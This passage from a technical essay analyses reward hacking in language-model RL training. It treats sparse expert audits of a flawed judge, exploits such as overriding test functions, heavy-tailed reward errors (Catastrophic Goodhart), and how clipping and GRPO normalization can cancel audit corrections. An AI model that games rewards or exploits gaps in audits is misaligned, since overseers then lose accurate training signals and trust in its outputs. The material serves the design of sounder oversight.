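The theorem doesn't specify how long a policy will take to find the best option. In simulations for *Small steps no more*, policies chose among four options, with ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. All ten runs found the best option quickly at learning rates of 1 and 10. After a million steps, one run at a learning rate of 100 and three runs at 1,000 were still far from it, because their policies had become nearly certain to choose a worse option. The rewards in those simulations had random errors with a standard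 deviation of only 0.1, whereas the standard deviation for an exploit is about 10 at a 1% audit rate. Since the algorithm multiplies the learning rate by the reward, a reward of −99 moves the parameters as far as a reward of −1 would with a learning rate 99 times as large.

A smaller learning rate avoids the trap but takes more steps. In the one-step example, the noise variance of the mean reward was 39 times the squared signal. If the gradient were equally noisy, the step size that maximizes the guaranteed improvement in the bound above would be about one fortieth of the best step size without noise. The guaranteed improvement per step would shrink by the same factor, so the trainer would need about 40 times as many steps.

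If the growth rate g is proportional to the learning rate, cutting the learning rate to a tenth also cuts the expected rise, g/(Nρ), to a tenth, from 39 points to 4 at an audit rate of 0.1%. But the run then takes ten times as many steps to learn the task, and so ten times as many audits. Raising the audit rate tenfold at the original learning rate gives the same 4 points with the same number of audits and a tenth as many responses.

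The run of 307,200 responses that Wang and colleagues describe would need 3,072 audits at a rate of 1%, or 512 hours of expert time at ten minutes each. Making the learning ten times slower would require more than three million responses and 5,120 hours of expert time. The objection is correct that small steps make the correction work, but this is partly because they provide more audits for the same amount of learning.

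### When audits win

Audits win if experts see enough exploits before the exploits become common. To keep the rise before the first audited exploit below some limit in 95% of runs, the trainer needs

Nρ ≥ 3g / limit

audits per step, since e^(−3) is about 5%. For a limit of 5 percentage points and a growth rate of 0.1, this is six audits per step, or 2.3% of 256 responses. For a growth rate of 0.03, fewer than two per step are enough.

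One audited exploit is a noisy correction, however, so a stricter test is whether the signal reaches twice the noise before the exploit rate multiplies by e. That takes four audited exploits within 1/g steps, and it happens only once the exploit rate is at least 4g/(Nρ). These are the values for a growth rate of 0.1 and 256 responses per step:

| Audit rate | Audits per step | Mean rise before first audited exploit | Rise exceeded in 1 run in 20 | Exploit rate at which signal is twice noise |
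|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 39 points | formula fails | never |
| 1% | 2.6 | 3.9 points | 11.7 points | 16% |
| 5% | 12.8 | 0.8 points | 2.3 points | 3.1% |
| 20% | 51.2 | 0.2 points | 0.6 points | 0.8% |

At an audit rate of 5% or more, the correction becomes reliable while exploits are still a minority of responses. At 1%, the outcome depends on the growth rate and on luck. At 0.1%, the signal would not reach twice the noise even if every response were an exploit. All the percentages in the table are proportional to the growth rate, g.

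The policy must also still write some correct responses, and the exploits must be similar enough for a penalty on one to affect the others. Moya and colleagues prove a guarantee that combines these requirements for an idealized version of their own correction, with exact gradients and audits that cover every exploit the policy produces. Let D be the strongest pressure toward exploits during training, λ the strength the trainer gives the correction, and κ a measure of how effectively the correction reduces the exploit share. After time t, the exploit share s among accepted responses satisfies

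s(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · s(0) + (D/(4λκ)) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

The initial share fades, leaving at most D/(4λκ). Like g/(Nρ), this limit is a growth rate divided by a measure of opposing effort. If the pressure persists, some exploits can survive without violating the guarantee. A stronger correction lowers the limit, but it also amplifies the noise when audits are sparse.

### Early warning

A trainer who knew that an exploit was about to spread could raise the audit rate in time or choose training settings that slow it down. In 2026, two projects tested whether the spread can be predicted.

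The first comes from the research organization EleutherAI, which tried to measure exploits while they were still too rare to observe. It generated 1,200 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately flawed checker, trained the open model GPT-OSS-20b on examples of some kinds of exploit, and tested it on others at a series of checkpoints. To produce rare exploits more often, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning. They had this copy write reasoning, then had the original model continue from the first few words or more. They weighted each resulting exploit by the original model's probability of writing that opening, divided by the copy's. This method is called importance sampling. Like the audit correction, it is unbiased but depends on rare, very large weights.

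The method failed in much the same way. At the first checkpoint, the true exploit rate was about 3 in 10,000, but the estimate was 3 in a billion. Early estimates depended on a handful of successful samples and were two to five orders of magnitude too low. They became roughly accurate only when exploits were common enough to count directly. Reasoning about how to cheat was also the wrong starting point for the method, because 62.5% of the 56 early exploits at one checkpoint contained no words about exploiting anything and seemed to be accidents.

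The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the trend to predict which of 16 combinations of model and exploit would later exceed an exploit rate of 10%. It scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that a combination that later exceeded 10% had a steeper trend than one that did not (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.90 at the earliest cutoff and 1.00 at the next, but 0.27 and 0.52 when another language model wrote the reasoning.

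EleutherAI cautions that the test was too easy. Only two of the ten cases that did not emerge came from the model trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish that model from others trained on unrelated material. The training also used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so the exploits did not grow through the feedback loop that audits have to outpace.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, used real reinforcement learning and predicted before a run began when exploitation would start. They recorded 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems, covering 33 combinations of settings, with 256 responses per step by default. In most runs, the exploit was to write a test function that the grader would run in place of the real tests. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are exploits.

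Their simulator tracks three probabilities for each problem instead of training a language model. These are the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else. At each step, it draws responses from these probabilities, calculates their advantages as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities for all problems. It uses real runs to estimate how strongly a success or an exploit on one problem affects the others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset times.

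Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict onset for a model with 4 billion. They tested the predictions on eight combinations of settings, with ten real runs each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when it was estimated from five real runs with the same settings. The simulator also ranked the combinations better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67. Both methods had zero error for the combination with the lowest learning rate, probably because exploits never reached half of the responses in those runs, in which case the scoring records the last step as the onset. Excluding that combination raises the average errors to 12.9% and 26.9%.

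The exploit rate before training did not determine onset, since some policies that started with more exploits took longer to reach 50%. Even with the same starting policy, changing the learning rate or the order of the problems shifted onset, and sampling more responses per problem made it earlier. In the formula g/(Nρ), a larger N means more audits, which catch the exploit earlier, but it loses part of that gain if it also raises g.

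Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orders, which delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders. The ten small runs needed to fit the simulator took about 133 hours of GPU time, compared with 49 hours for a single run of the larger model. A trainer who knows roughly when onset will occur could concentrate expert audits in the steps leading up to it.

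This kind of forecast needs examples of the exploit. The simulator learns from runs in which a detector has already labeled the exploits, and EleutherAI's method fine-tunes a copy of the model on examples of the exploit. If nobody has noticed a blind spot, the trainer has no such examples and has to rely on random audits to find the first one.

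## Judge errors that are rare but very large

In most of the examples so far, the judge was never wrong by more than 1, and corrections became large only because the trainer divided by a small audit rate. A learned reward model can be wrong by much more. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why the scores of such models have no natural maximum. The training loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected response grows, so training always pushes the scores further apart. If one response in 10,000 gets an undeserved score of 10,000, that mistake alone adds 1 to the average reward.

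### Light and heavy tails

The judge's error on a response is J − G, its score minus the expert label. Errors are light-tailed if the probability of an error above x shrinks at least as fast as some exponential e^(−tx), with t > 0, as x grows. They are heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than every such exponential.

Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. With a standard deviation of 1, an error above 10 has a probability of less than one in 10²³. Errors that follow a power law are heavy-tailed. If the probability of an error above x is x^(−1.5), for x of 1 or more, then 3.2% of errors are above 10, 0.1% are above 100, and one in a million is above 10,000, while the average error is only 3.

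A model that writes texts of limited length has a finite number of possible responses, so there is a limit to how large its judge's errors can be. The distinction still matters if the errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Trainers often rely on the KL penalty to limit the harm from a flawed judge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely. If the judge's scores for the starting policy's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target average score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy beats the target while staying within the limit. If true quality is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence allows only a tiny change in average quality. The policy can therefore earn an arbitrarily high average score while being almost no better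 than the starting model.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold, t, and raise the share of responses that score above it to c/t, where c is the desired gain. Multiply the probabilities of all these responses by the same factor, and scale the other responses down slightly. Each response above the threshold contributes more than t to the total, so together they add at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about

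(c/t) × ln[ (c/t) / P(score > t) ]

As t grows, the factor c/t shrinks and the logarithm grows. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the product does not go to zero.

If the starting policy's scores follow the power law above, their average is 3. These are the results for c = 10:

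| Threshold | Share above it, before | Share above it, after | New average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 100 | 33 | 0.048 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 10,000 | 33 | 0.0007 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 32 billion | 1 in a million | 33 | 0.000009 |

When the threshold is 100,000, the new policy differs from the old one on only one response in 10,000. If expert labels lie between 0 and 1, the average label can change by at most 0.0001. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence would allow the average score to rise by less than 0.04.

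The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence would more likely both grow if the penalty weight were fixed. They produced the basic pattern in one experiment by adding an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward model's score. They then trained a policy with 1 billion parameters, adjusting the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. The score passed one billion and the responses filled with "the", which clipping the rewards would have prevented.

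### Tails in real reward models

To test whether real judges have such tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

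Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so another experiment searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only 2.24 and was extremely improbable. Using it for 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

This is reassuring about ordinary responses, but 16,000 samples provide little evidence about very rare ones. A mistake that occurs once in 100,000 responses has only a 15% chance of appearing in such a sample. The search also covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

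Later work has not found heavy tails in ordinary use either. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavy artificially. They raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the scores in the same order, and trained a policy with GRPO. With a KL penalty, the responses' ratings from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

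When Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, the rating rose and leveled off. Rényi divergence raises the ratio of new to old probabilities to a power, so it gives a larger penalty than KL does for making a rare response much more likely. Their guarantee covers some heavy tails but not power laws. In the example above, a Rényi divergence of order 2 would also shrink to zero as the threshold rises, and only an order above 3 would prevent this.

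*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports score distributions with tails ranging from light to heavy across 500 prompts. The paper scales scores to lie between 0 and 1, so a heavy tail here means that many responses score near the maximum, which isn't evidence of very large errors.

A judge with light-tailed errors can still be unsafe, depending on which responses the errors fall on. Kwa and colleagues prove that if light-tailed errors are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. This result can fail if the errors are not independent of quality. In one of their examples, the judge makes normally distributed errors on middling responses and none on very good or very bad ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the most extreme scores go to middling responses.

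*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that quality and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, selecting for higher scores still improves quality, even when they are correlated. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to fall on poor responses. In that case, selecting for higher scores drives quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a worse case, in which the error's tail is thickest for the worst responses and quality falls without limit. A blind spot also ties large errors to bad responses, so results that assume independence are a poor guide to exploits.

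### Infinite variance in the audit correction

The audit correction equals −(Z/ρ) times the judge's error. Z is 0 or 1, so Z² is the same as Z and has an average of ρ. For responses drawn from a fixed policy, this gives:

E[correction] = −E[error]

E[correction²] = E[error²] / ρ

Under the power law, the average error is 3, so the correction has a finite average and the expected reward is correct. But errors up to size T contribute 3(√T − 1) to the mean square, which grows without limit as T increases, so the correction has infinite variance. Raising the audit rate from 1% to 50% doesn't change this, because dividing an infinite variance by any finite number leaves it infinite. Auditing every response would remove the infinite variance, since the judge's score would then cancel out of every reward.

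The average correction still converges to the right value, but slowly. Under this power law, its typical error shrinks with the cube root of the number of audits, so making the error ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many audits. If the variance were finite, it would take 100 times as many.

Confidence intervals become unreliable too. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, and the standard error is calculated from the spread of the sample. In 37% of samples of 100 audits, no error is above 21.5, although errors that large account for 22% of the true average. In these samples, the estimate is usually too low and the interval is too narrow, because the missing errors would have raised the average and widened the interval.

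Statisticians face a similar problem whenever they divide by small selection probabilities. *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (Ma and Wang, 2018) shows that the resulting estimates may not follow a normal distribution even in large samples.

Small learning rates also lose their guarantee if the gradient's variance is infinite, because the bound on expected improvement quoted by Chung and colleagues then guarantees no improvement at any step size. The convergence theorem for two options doesn't apply either, because it requires bounded rewards. Theory for KL-regularized training has a similar gap. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

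### Frequency against severity

An exploit of finite size can cause much the same problem. The table shows four hypothetical exploits in a run of 307,200 responses with a 1% audit rate. Each has an expert label of 0, and its frequency multiplied by its overrating is 0.1. The variance shown is the average per response due to the audit draw.

| Share of responses | Overrating | Gain in average score | Expected audited exploits | Chance of auditing none | Variance |
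|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 307 | about 0 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 31 | about 0 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 5% | 990 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 74% | 9,900 |

The policy gains the same amount from each exploit, but experts find the severe ones far less often. If a severe exploit makes up 0.01% of responses, experts audit no examples of it in 74% of runs. In the other 26%, an audited exploit earns −99,000.

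A trainer who tried to measure this exploit's value with 200 random audits would have a 98% chance of finding no instances of it. In that case, if the judge were otherwise accurate, the trainer would estimate an average error of 0, with a zero-width confidence interval, when the true average was 0.1.

The construction behind Catastrophic Goodhart makes the same trade, with scores above t occurring at a frequency of c/t. Kwa and colleagues argue that a cap on the KL divergence could encourage such trades, because a policy can raise its score within the cap by making its exploits more severe while reducing either their frequency or the quality of its other responses. They expect the policy to reduce quality once its score is already high, in which case exploits would not become rarer. They based this argument on a toy model and did not test it.

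Severe exploits may also not stay rare. When the policy happens to write an exploit that scores 1,000, the update is very large, which makes the exploit more common and easier to catch. The table therefore describes a policy that is fixed, or kept nearly fixed by something like a KL cap.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to cap the judge's score. With a maximum of 1, an exploit in 0.01% of responses adds at most 0.0001 to the average score. The policy can then gain much only by writing exploits often, and audits find frequent exploits quickly. If the trainer applies the cap before drawing the audits, the correction remains unbiased, because its derivation holds for any judge. Clipping the corrected reward afterward introduces bias.

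When expert labels also lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1, so the variance is finite. With an audit rate ρ of 1%, the variance can still reach 99 because of the division by ρ.

Capping only the judge's score may not be enough. An expert might give −1,000 to a program that deletes a user's files, and a judge that accepted the program with a score of 1 would be wrong by 1,001. If the expert's labels were capped too, deleting the files would count the same as an ordinary failure. Kwa and colleagues give a similar example, in which a stock-trading agent whose profits and losses are clipped has no incentive to make profits larger than the cap or to keep losses from exceeding it.

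Niu and colleagues avoid large scores by ranking the responses in a group and spreading the ranks evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance of the reward cannot exceed 0.25. The method raised results on a writing benchmark by 0.8 and 1.6 points for two existing reward models. Ranking limits the size of an error, but an exploit that the judge ranks first still gets the full reward.

Truncation does not change the judge but ignores corrections above some size. Under the power law, ignoring errors above 100 reduces the mean square from infinity to 27. It also removes 0.3 from the true average error of 3, all of it from the most overrated responses. *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (2024) reports the same tradeoff for estimates that divide by selection probabilities. When the variance is infinite, trimming makes the estimate approximately normal in large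 samples but leaves a bias that needs a separate correction.

Median-of-means is a robust way to average that divides the data into groups, averages each one and takes the median of those averages. A few extreme values can therefore spoil only a few groups. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) surveys the method's guarantees. For any distribution with finite variance, the method's accuracy is within a constant factor of what normally distributed data would allow. It also works with infinite variance if some moment of order above 1 is finite, as it is for the power law here.

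This method is weak for audits because a rare exploit looks just like an outlier. If 1,000 audits are divided into ten groups, the exploit with a frequency of 0.1% and an overrating of 100 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in each group. The median is therefore almost always 0, although the true average error is 0.1. Each group would need about 700 audits for most groups to contain the exploit. Missing the exploit doesn't contradict the method's guarantee, which allows an error larger than 0.1 with only 1,000 audits. But a trainer who used the median would usually discard the evidence that the audits were meant to find.

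Auditing high scores more often reduces the noise without adding bias, if the trainer divides each correction by the audit probability actually used. Suppose the audit rate is 1% times the score, capped at 100%. The variances in the frequency table then become 9.9, 9, 0 and 0, and the expected number of audited exploits is at least 31 in every case.

The same approach works for the power law. If experts audit every response that scores above 100, and 1% of the rest, they need only about 10% more audits than at a flat 1% rate. The remaining errors have a mean square of about 27, so the variance from the audit draw is about 2,700 instead of infinite. Truncation at 100 leaves the same mean square but ignores the largest errors, which the extra audits correct.

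Judge errors tend to do the most damage among high-scoring responses. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a judge that is inaccurate only among these responses can seem acceptable while the policy is near its starting point, but the policy's win rate collapses as it moves away from that point. If experts audit high-scoring responses, they must also check the good ones, and their workload grows as training produces more of them. This method also depends on severe errors showing up as unusually high scores.

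### Judges with bounded scores

Most current judges return bounded or binary scores, which limits how far these results apply. A test suite passes or fails a program, and a rubric has a maximum total. Niu and colleagues describe feedback from rule-based checkers as typically binary. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that large training runs with rule-based rewards have succeeded without a KL penalty.

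Catastrophic Goodhart cannot happen when a judge's scores are bounded, because changing a few rare responses barely raises the average score. The infinite variance also disappears if the expert labels are bounded. The heavy-tail results therefore matter mainly for reward models with unbounded scores and for tasks in which some failures are far worse than others.

However, the corrections are still divided by ρ, so when audits are sparse they are large as well as rare. A bounded exploit can therefore become common before experts have seen enough examples of it.

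## How clipping and normalization make the correction biased again

Large, rare corrections make training erratic. Standard ways to contain them include capping rewards, dividing advantages by their spread, and limiting how far one update can move the policy. Each of these can bring back the bias that the audit correction removes.

The corrected reward is right only on average, and it stays right on average only through linear steps: adding constants, multiplying by constants and summing. With a nonlinear step, averaging the rewards before the step usually gives a different result from averaging them after it. For example, +99 and −99 average zero, but if the trainer clips rewards below −5 to −5, they become +99 and −5, which average +47.

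### Capping the reward

Suppose the trainer raises every reward below −C to −C. An unaudited exploit still earns +1, but an audited one now earns −C instead of 1 − 1/ρ. Its expected reward is

(1 − ρ) − ρC = 1 − ρ(1 + C)

The exploit's expected reward is positive whenever ρ is below 1/(1 + C). The floor changes an audited exploit's reward only if 1 − 1/ρ is below −C, which is the same condition. Any floor that changes that reward therefore leaves the exploit with a positive expected reward.

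With C = 5 and an audit rate of 1%, the expected reward is 0.99 − 0.05 = +0.94. Without audits it would be +1, so the floor removes 94% of the correction.

| Audit rate | Audited exploit, no floor | Audited exploit, floor of −5 | Expected reward with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −99 | −5 | +0.94 |
| 5% | −19 | −5 | +0.70 |
| 10% | −9 | −5 | +0.40 |
| 20% | −4 | −4 | 0 |

A ceiling similarly under-rewards correct responses that the judge rejects. At a 1% audit rate, such a response should earn +100 when an expert audits it. With a ceiling of 5, it earns 0.05 on average instead of 1.

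Some trainers cap the multiplier 1/ρ instead of the reward. *PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) calculates the resulting bias for a related problem. Its method saves computation by finishing only some of the responses a policy starts, then divides each observed gradient term by its chance of being observed. If the trainer caps the multiplier at w, a term observed with probability ρ keeps a fraction wρ of its proper weight whenever wρ is below 1. For audits at a 1% rate, a cap of 50 would keep half the correction, so an exploit would earn +0.5 on average.

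### What subtracting the group mean preserves

GRPO next subtracts the group's mean reward. This step is linear, so the expected gradient stays correct. Li and colleagues also derive exactly how audits enter that gradient. If an audit occurs with probability ρ and lowers an exploit's reward by d, the exploit's expected reward is the judge's score minus ρd.

The audits therefore affect the expected gradient only through the product ρd for each exploit. Lowering the reward by 2 every time, by 4 half the time, or by 200 1% of the time gives the same expected gradient.

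The original GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticizes this because long wrong responses receive a weaker penalty per token than short ones. However, it doesn't bias the audit correction, because a response's length is known before the random draw that decides whether to audit it, so an exploit's frequent rewards and its rare penalty shrink by the same factor.

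Leaving out groups with equal rewards is harmless too, since their advantages are zero. But some trainers replace them with new groups until the batch is full, so the audit draw affects which groups enter the batch. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that even with accurate rewards, the groups that remain are unrepresentative. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, their formula gives an average success rate of 17.6% in the remaining groups of eight. The group mean is therefore an average of 7.6 percentage points too high as a baseline. They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias.

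### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original GRPO also divides centered advantages by the group's standard deviation, and here the correction fails badly. In the earlier group of four, the judge's scores are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the second response is an exploit. At a 1% audit rate, the normalized advantages (with the population standard deviation) are:

| Draw for response 2 | Response 1 (correct) | Response 2 (exploit) | Responses 3 and 4 (wrong) |
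|---|---|---|---|
| Unaudited (99%) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Audited (1%) | +0.593 | −1.732 | +0.570 |
| Average | +0.996 | +0.973 | −0.984 |
| Expert labels for all four | +1.732 | −0.577 | −0.577 |

The exploit's average advantage should be −0.577, but it is +0.973, almost the same as without audits. The reward of −99 raises the group's standard deviation to 43, and dividing by that shrinks the exploit's advantage from −74.5 to −1.732. A reward of −999 would give about the same advantage after normalization.

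Li and colleagues prove that there is always such a limit. Take a group of K responses and let e be one response's distance from the group mean. The other K − 1 distances must add up to −e, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at e²/(K − 1). The squared distances of the whole group therefore add up to at least e² + e²/(K − 1), or e²K/(K − 1). Dividing by K − 1 and taking the square root shows that the sample standard deviation is at least |e|√K/(K − 1). So:

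normalized advantage ≥ −(K − 1)/√K

The limit is −2.47 for groups of eight and −3.75 for groups of sixteen. As the penalty on one response grows, every other response in the group gets a normalized score approaching +1/√K, including wrong responses and any exploits the expert didn't audit.

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem. The differences among the other responses nearly disappear. In the group of four, the correct response is normally 2 units above the wrong ones. After the audit the difference is 0.023, so the policy learns almost nothing from that group about how to solve the problem.

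The effect is clearest when a group of eight contains one exploit and the other seven responses earn 0. The exploit's advantage is +2.47 without an audit and −2.47 with one, whatever the size of the penalty. At a 1% audit rate, its average advantage is +2.43, and it becomes negative only if experts audit more than half of such exploits.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a scoring rule meant to discourage guessing. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and declining to answer earns 0. With λ = 4.5, answering scores better on average than declining only when the chance of being right is above 82%. But once the policy answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, normalization makes every penalty act like λ = 1, and training favors answering whenever the chance of being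 right is above 50%.

### Eight responses with four exploits

Groups with several exploits are more complicated. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues work through a group of eight responses, made up of four exploits that the judge scores at 1.2 and four failures that it scores at 0.2. The trainer wants exploits to earn −0.8 on average and audits each with 28% probability, so a caught exploit earns −5.94. The push on exploits is the sum of their four advantages divided by eight, and a positive push tends to make exploits more likely.

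Working out the push for each possible number of caught exploits shows where normalization goes wrong:

| Exploits caught | Probability | Standard deviation | Push, centered | Push, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9% | 0.53 | +0.250 | +0.468 |
| 1 | 41.8% | 2.38 | −0.196 | −0.083 |
| 2 | 24.4% | 3.03 | −0.643 | −0.212 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 3.30 | −1.089 | −0.330 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 3.28 | −1.536 | −0.468 |
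| Average | | | −0.250 | +0.016 |

With centered advantages, each additional catch lowers the push by the same amount, 0.446, and the average is −0.25, the same as if experts checked everything and gave each exploit −0.8. With normalized advantages, a full audit gives −0.468 and no audit gives +0.468, but the reweighted correction averages +0.016, so the audits cancel the exploits' advantage without pushing the policy away from them.

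The difference comes from the standard deviations. When the expert catches nothing, dividing by 0.53 nearly doubles the advantages that favor the exploits. When the expert catches one exploit, dividing by 2.38 cuts the correction to less than half. The caught exploit then has an advantage of −2.42, while the three uncaught ones have +0.59 each and even the failures have +0.17. Uncaught exploits also gain from a catch when the advantages are only centered, but the caught exploit's penalty is then large enough to offset the uncaught exploits' positive advantages over many draws.

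Lower audit rates make this worse. At 1%, the expert catches none of the four exploits in 96% of draws. In the other 4%, the normalized push can't fall below −0.468, so the average push is at least +0.43 however large the penalty. Li and colleagues prove in general that the push returns to its unaudited value as the audit rate approaches zero.

How the audit draws are grouped now also matters. If a single draw determines whether all four exploits are audited, each exploit still has a 28% chance of an audit and the centered push is still −0.25. But the normalized push is +0.468 in 72% of cases and −0.468 in 28%, so it averages +0.206 instead of +0.016.

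Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, proves a general version of this result for AI agents that use tools with random outputs. In his example, one action always earns 0.9, and the other earns 1 with 80% probability and 0 otherwise. The risky action is worse on average, so training should discourage it. But if all responses in a group share one random outcome, the expected normalized update depends only on how often the risky action earns more than the safe one, minus how often it earns less. It earns slightly more 80% of the time, so training encourages it. An exploit under sparse audits is the same kind of gamble, with frequent small gains and a rare large loss.

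Larger groups help only if the outcomes are drawn separately. In Gupta's example, when they are, the normalized update points the wrong way for groups of up to 16 and the right way for groups of 32 and 64. With a shared outcome, the normalized update points the wrong way at every group size. Centered advantages always give the right direction.

Normalizing over the whole batch, another common practice, raises the limit on one response's advantage but doesn't remove it. Suppose half of 256 responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, so that an unaudited exploit has an advantage of about +1. If an audit lowers one exploit's reward to −99, its advantage becomes about −16. At a 1% audit rate, the exploit's advantage still averages about +0.83. The audit also raises the batch's standard deviation from 0.5 to 6.2, so every other response's effect shrinks about twelvefold.

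### Correcting the advantages instead

The simplest fix is to leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO does. A trainer who wants to keep it can normalize first and apply the correction afterward. Nazmus Sakib, Sadif Ahmed and Nafiu Rahman proposed this order for coding agents in October 2026, and Li and colleagues tested it in training.

The trainer calculates normalized advantages from the judge's scores, then audits the whole group with probability q. If the draw selects the group, the expert checks every response that the judge accepted, and the trainer calculates the normalized advantages again from the corrected verdicts. Let A(judge) and A(full) be a response's advantage before and after. The response enters training with

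corrected advantage = A(judge) + (Z/q) × [A(full) − A(judge)]

Only Z is random once the policy has generated the group, and Z/q averages 1. So the expected value is A(judge) + A(full) − A(judge) = A(full), the advantage under a full audit.

The proof is the same as for the corrected reward, but it now applies to the number that multiplies the gradient. The variance follows in the same way:

variance = (1 − q)/q × [A(full) − A(judge)]²

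In the group of eight, an exploit has an advantage of +0.935 before an audit and −0.935 after a full one. At q = 28%, training uses +0.935 if the expert skips the group and −5.75 if the expert audits it. These average −0.935, so the push on exploits is −0.468, as intended. The standard deviation is 3.0. Reducing q to 1% brings back the large, rare corrections, with an audited value of −186 and a standard deviation of 18.6.

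This method limits the variance caused by the audit draw even when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed. Normalized advantages in a group of eight lie between −2.47 and +2.47, so two of them differ by at most 4.95, however large the judge's error. The variance therefore can't exceed 24.5 × (1 − q)/q.

The expected number of expert labels is the same as with individual audits at the same rate. In the group of eight, it is 4 × 0.28 = 1.12 either way. But the expert must check all of a group's accepted responses or none, because A(full) depends on every reward in the group. The trainer must also switch off the training program's own normalization, because a second division would bring back the bias.

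The target is a full audit with normalization, which does not maximize exactly the average expert label. Bay and Yearick cite the result that, ignoring clipping, normalized GRPO on large groups maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p, the probability of a correct response. So an extra percentage point of p counts five times as much on a problem the policy solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time. With labels of 0 and 1, normalization changes the weight of each problem but still favors correct responses over wrong ones.

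Another repair is to divide the centered, corrected rewards by the standard deviation of the judge's scores. The scores are known before the draw, so the division is linear with respect to the audits. In the group of eight, this also gives an expected push of −0.468. The repair fails when the judge gives every response the same score, because the divisor is then zero.

### Nonlinear steps in the optimizer

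Even when the expected gradient is correct, the expected change in the model's parameters can be wrong, because three common parts of the optimizer treat a single large correction differently from many small rewards. The calculations below use simplified numbers to show the direction of each effect.

The clipped probability ratio is the safety limit that GRPO took from proximal policy optimization. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. With a limit of 20%, the token contributes

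min[ r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A ]

where clip moves r to the nearer end of the range if it lies outside. The push therefore stops once the probability has moved 20% in the direction that the advantage favors.

At the first update after sampling, r is 1 for every token, so the limit has no effect. Nomand and colleagues point out that their unbiasedness result holds only at that update. The limit matters when the trainer makes several updates from one batch. Li and colleagues made one update per batch in their LeetCode runs and two in their other environment, an arithmetic task called Countdown-Code.

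In later updates, the limit tends to weaken audit corrections. Suppose each reward of +1 raises the log-probability of an exploit's tokens by 0.01, for a total rise of 0.99 over 99 batches. An audit should reverse all of it at once by cutting the probability to 37% of its value, but the push stops once the probability is below 80% of that value. One large step can still carry the probability well past the limit. The limit also doesn't apply to a token with a negative advantage that has become more likely since sampling. The push on that token grows with r, which helps the correction but can make training less stable.

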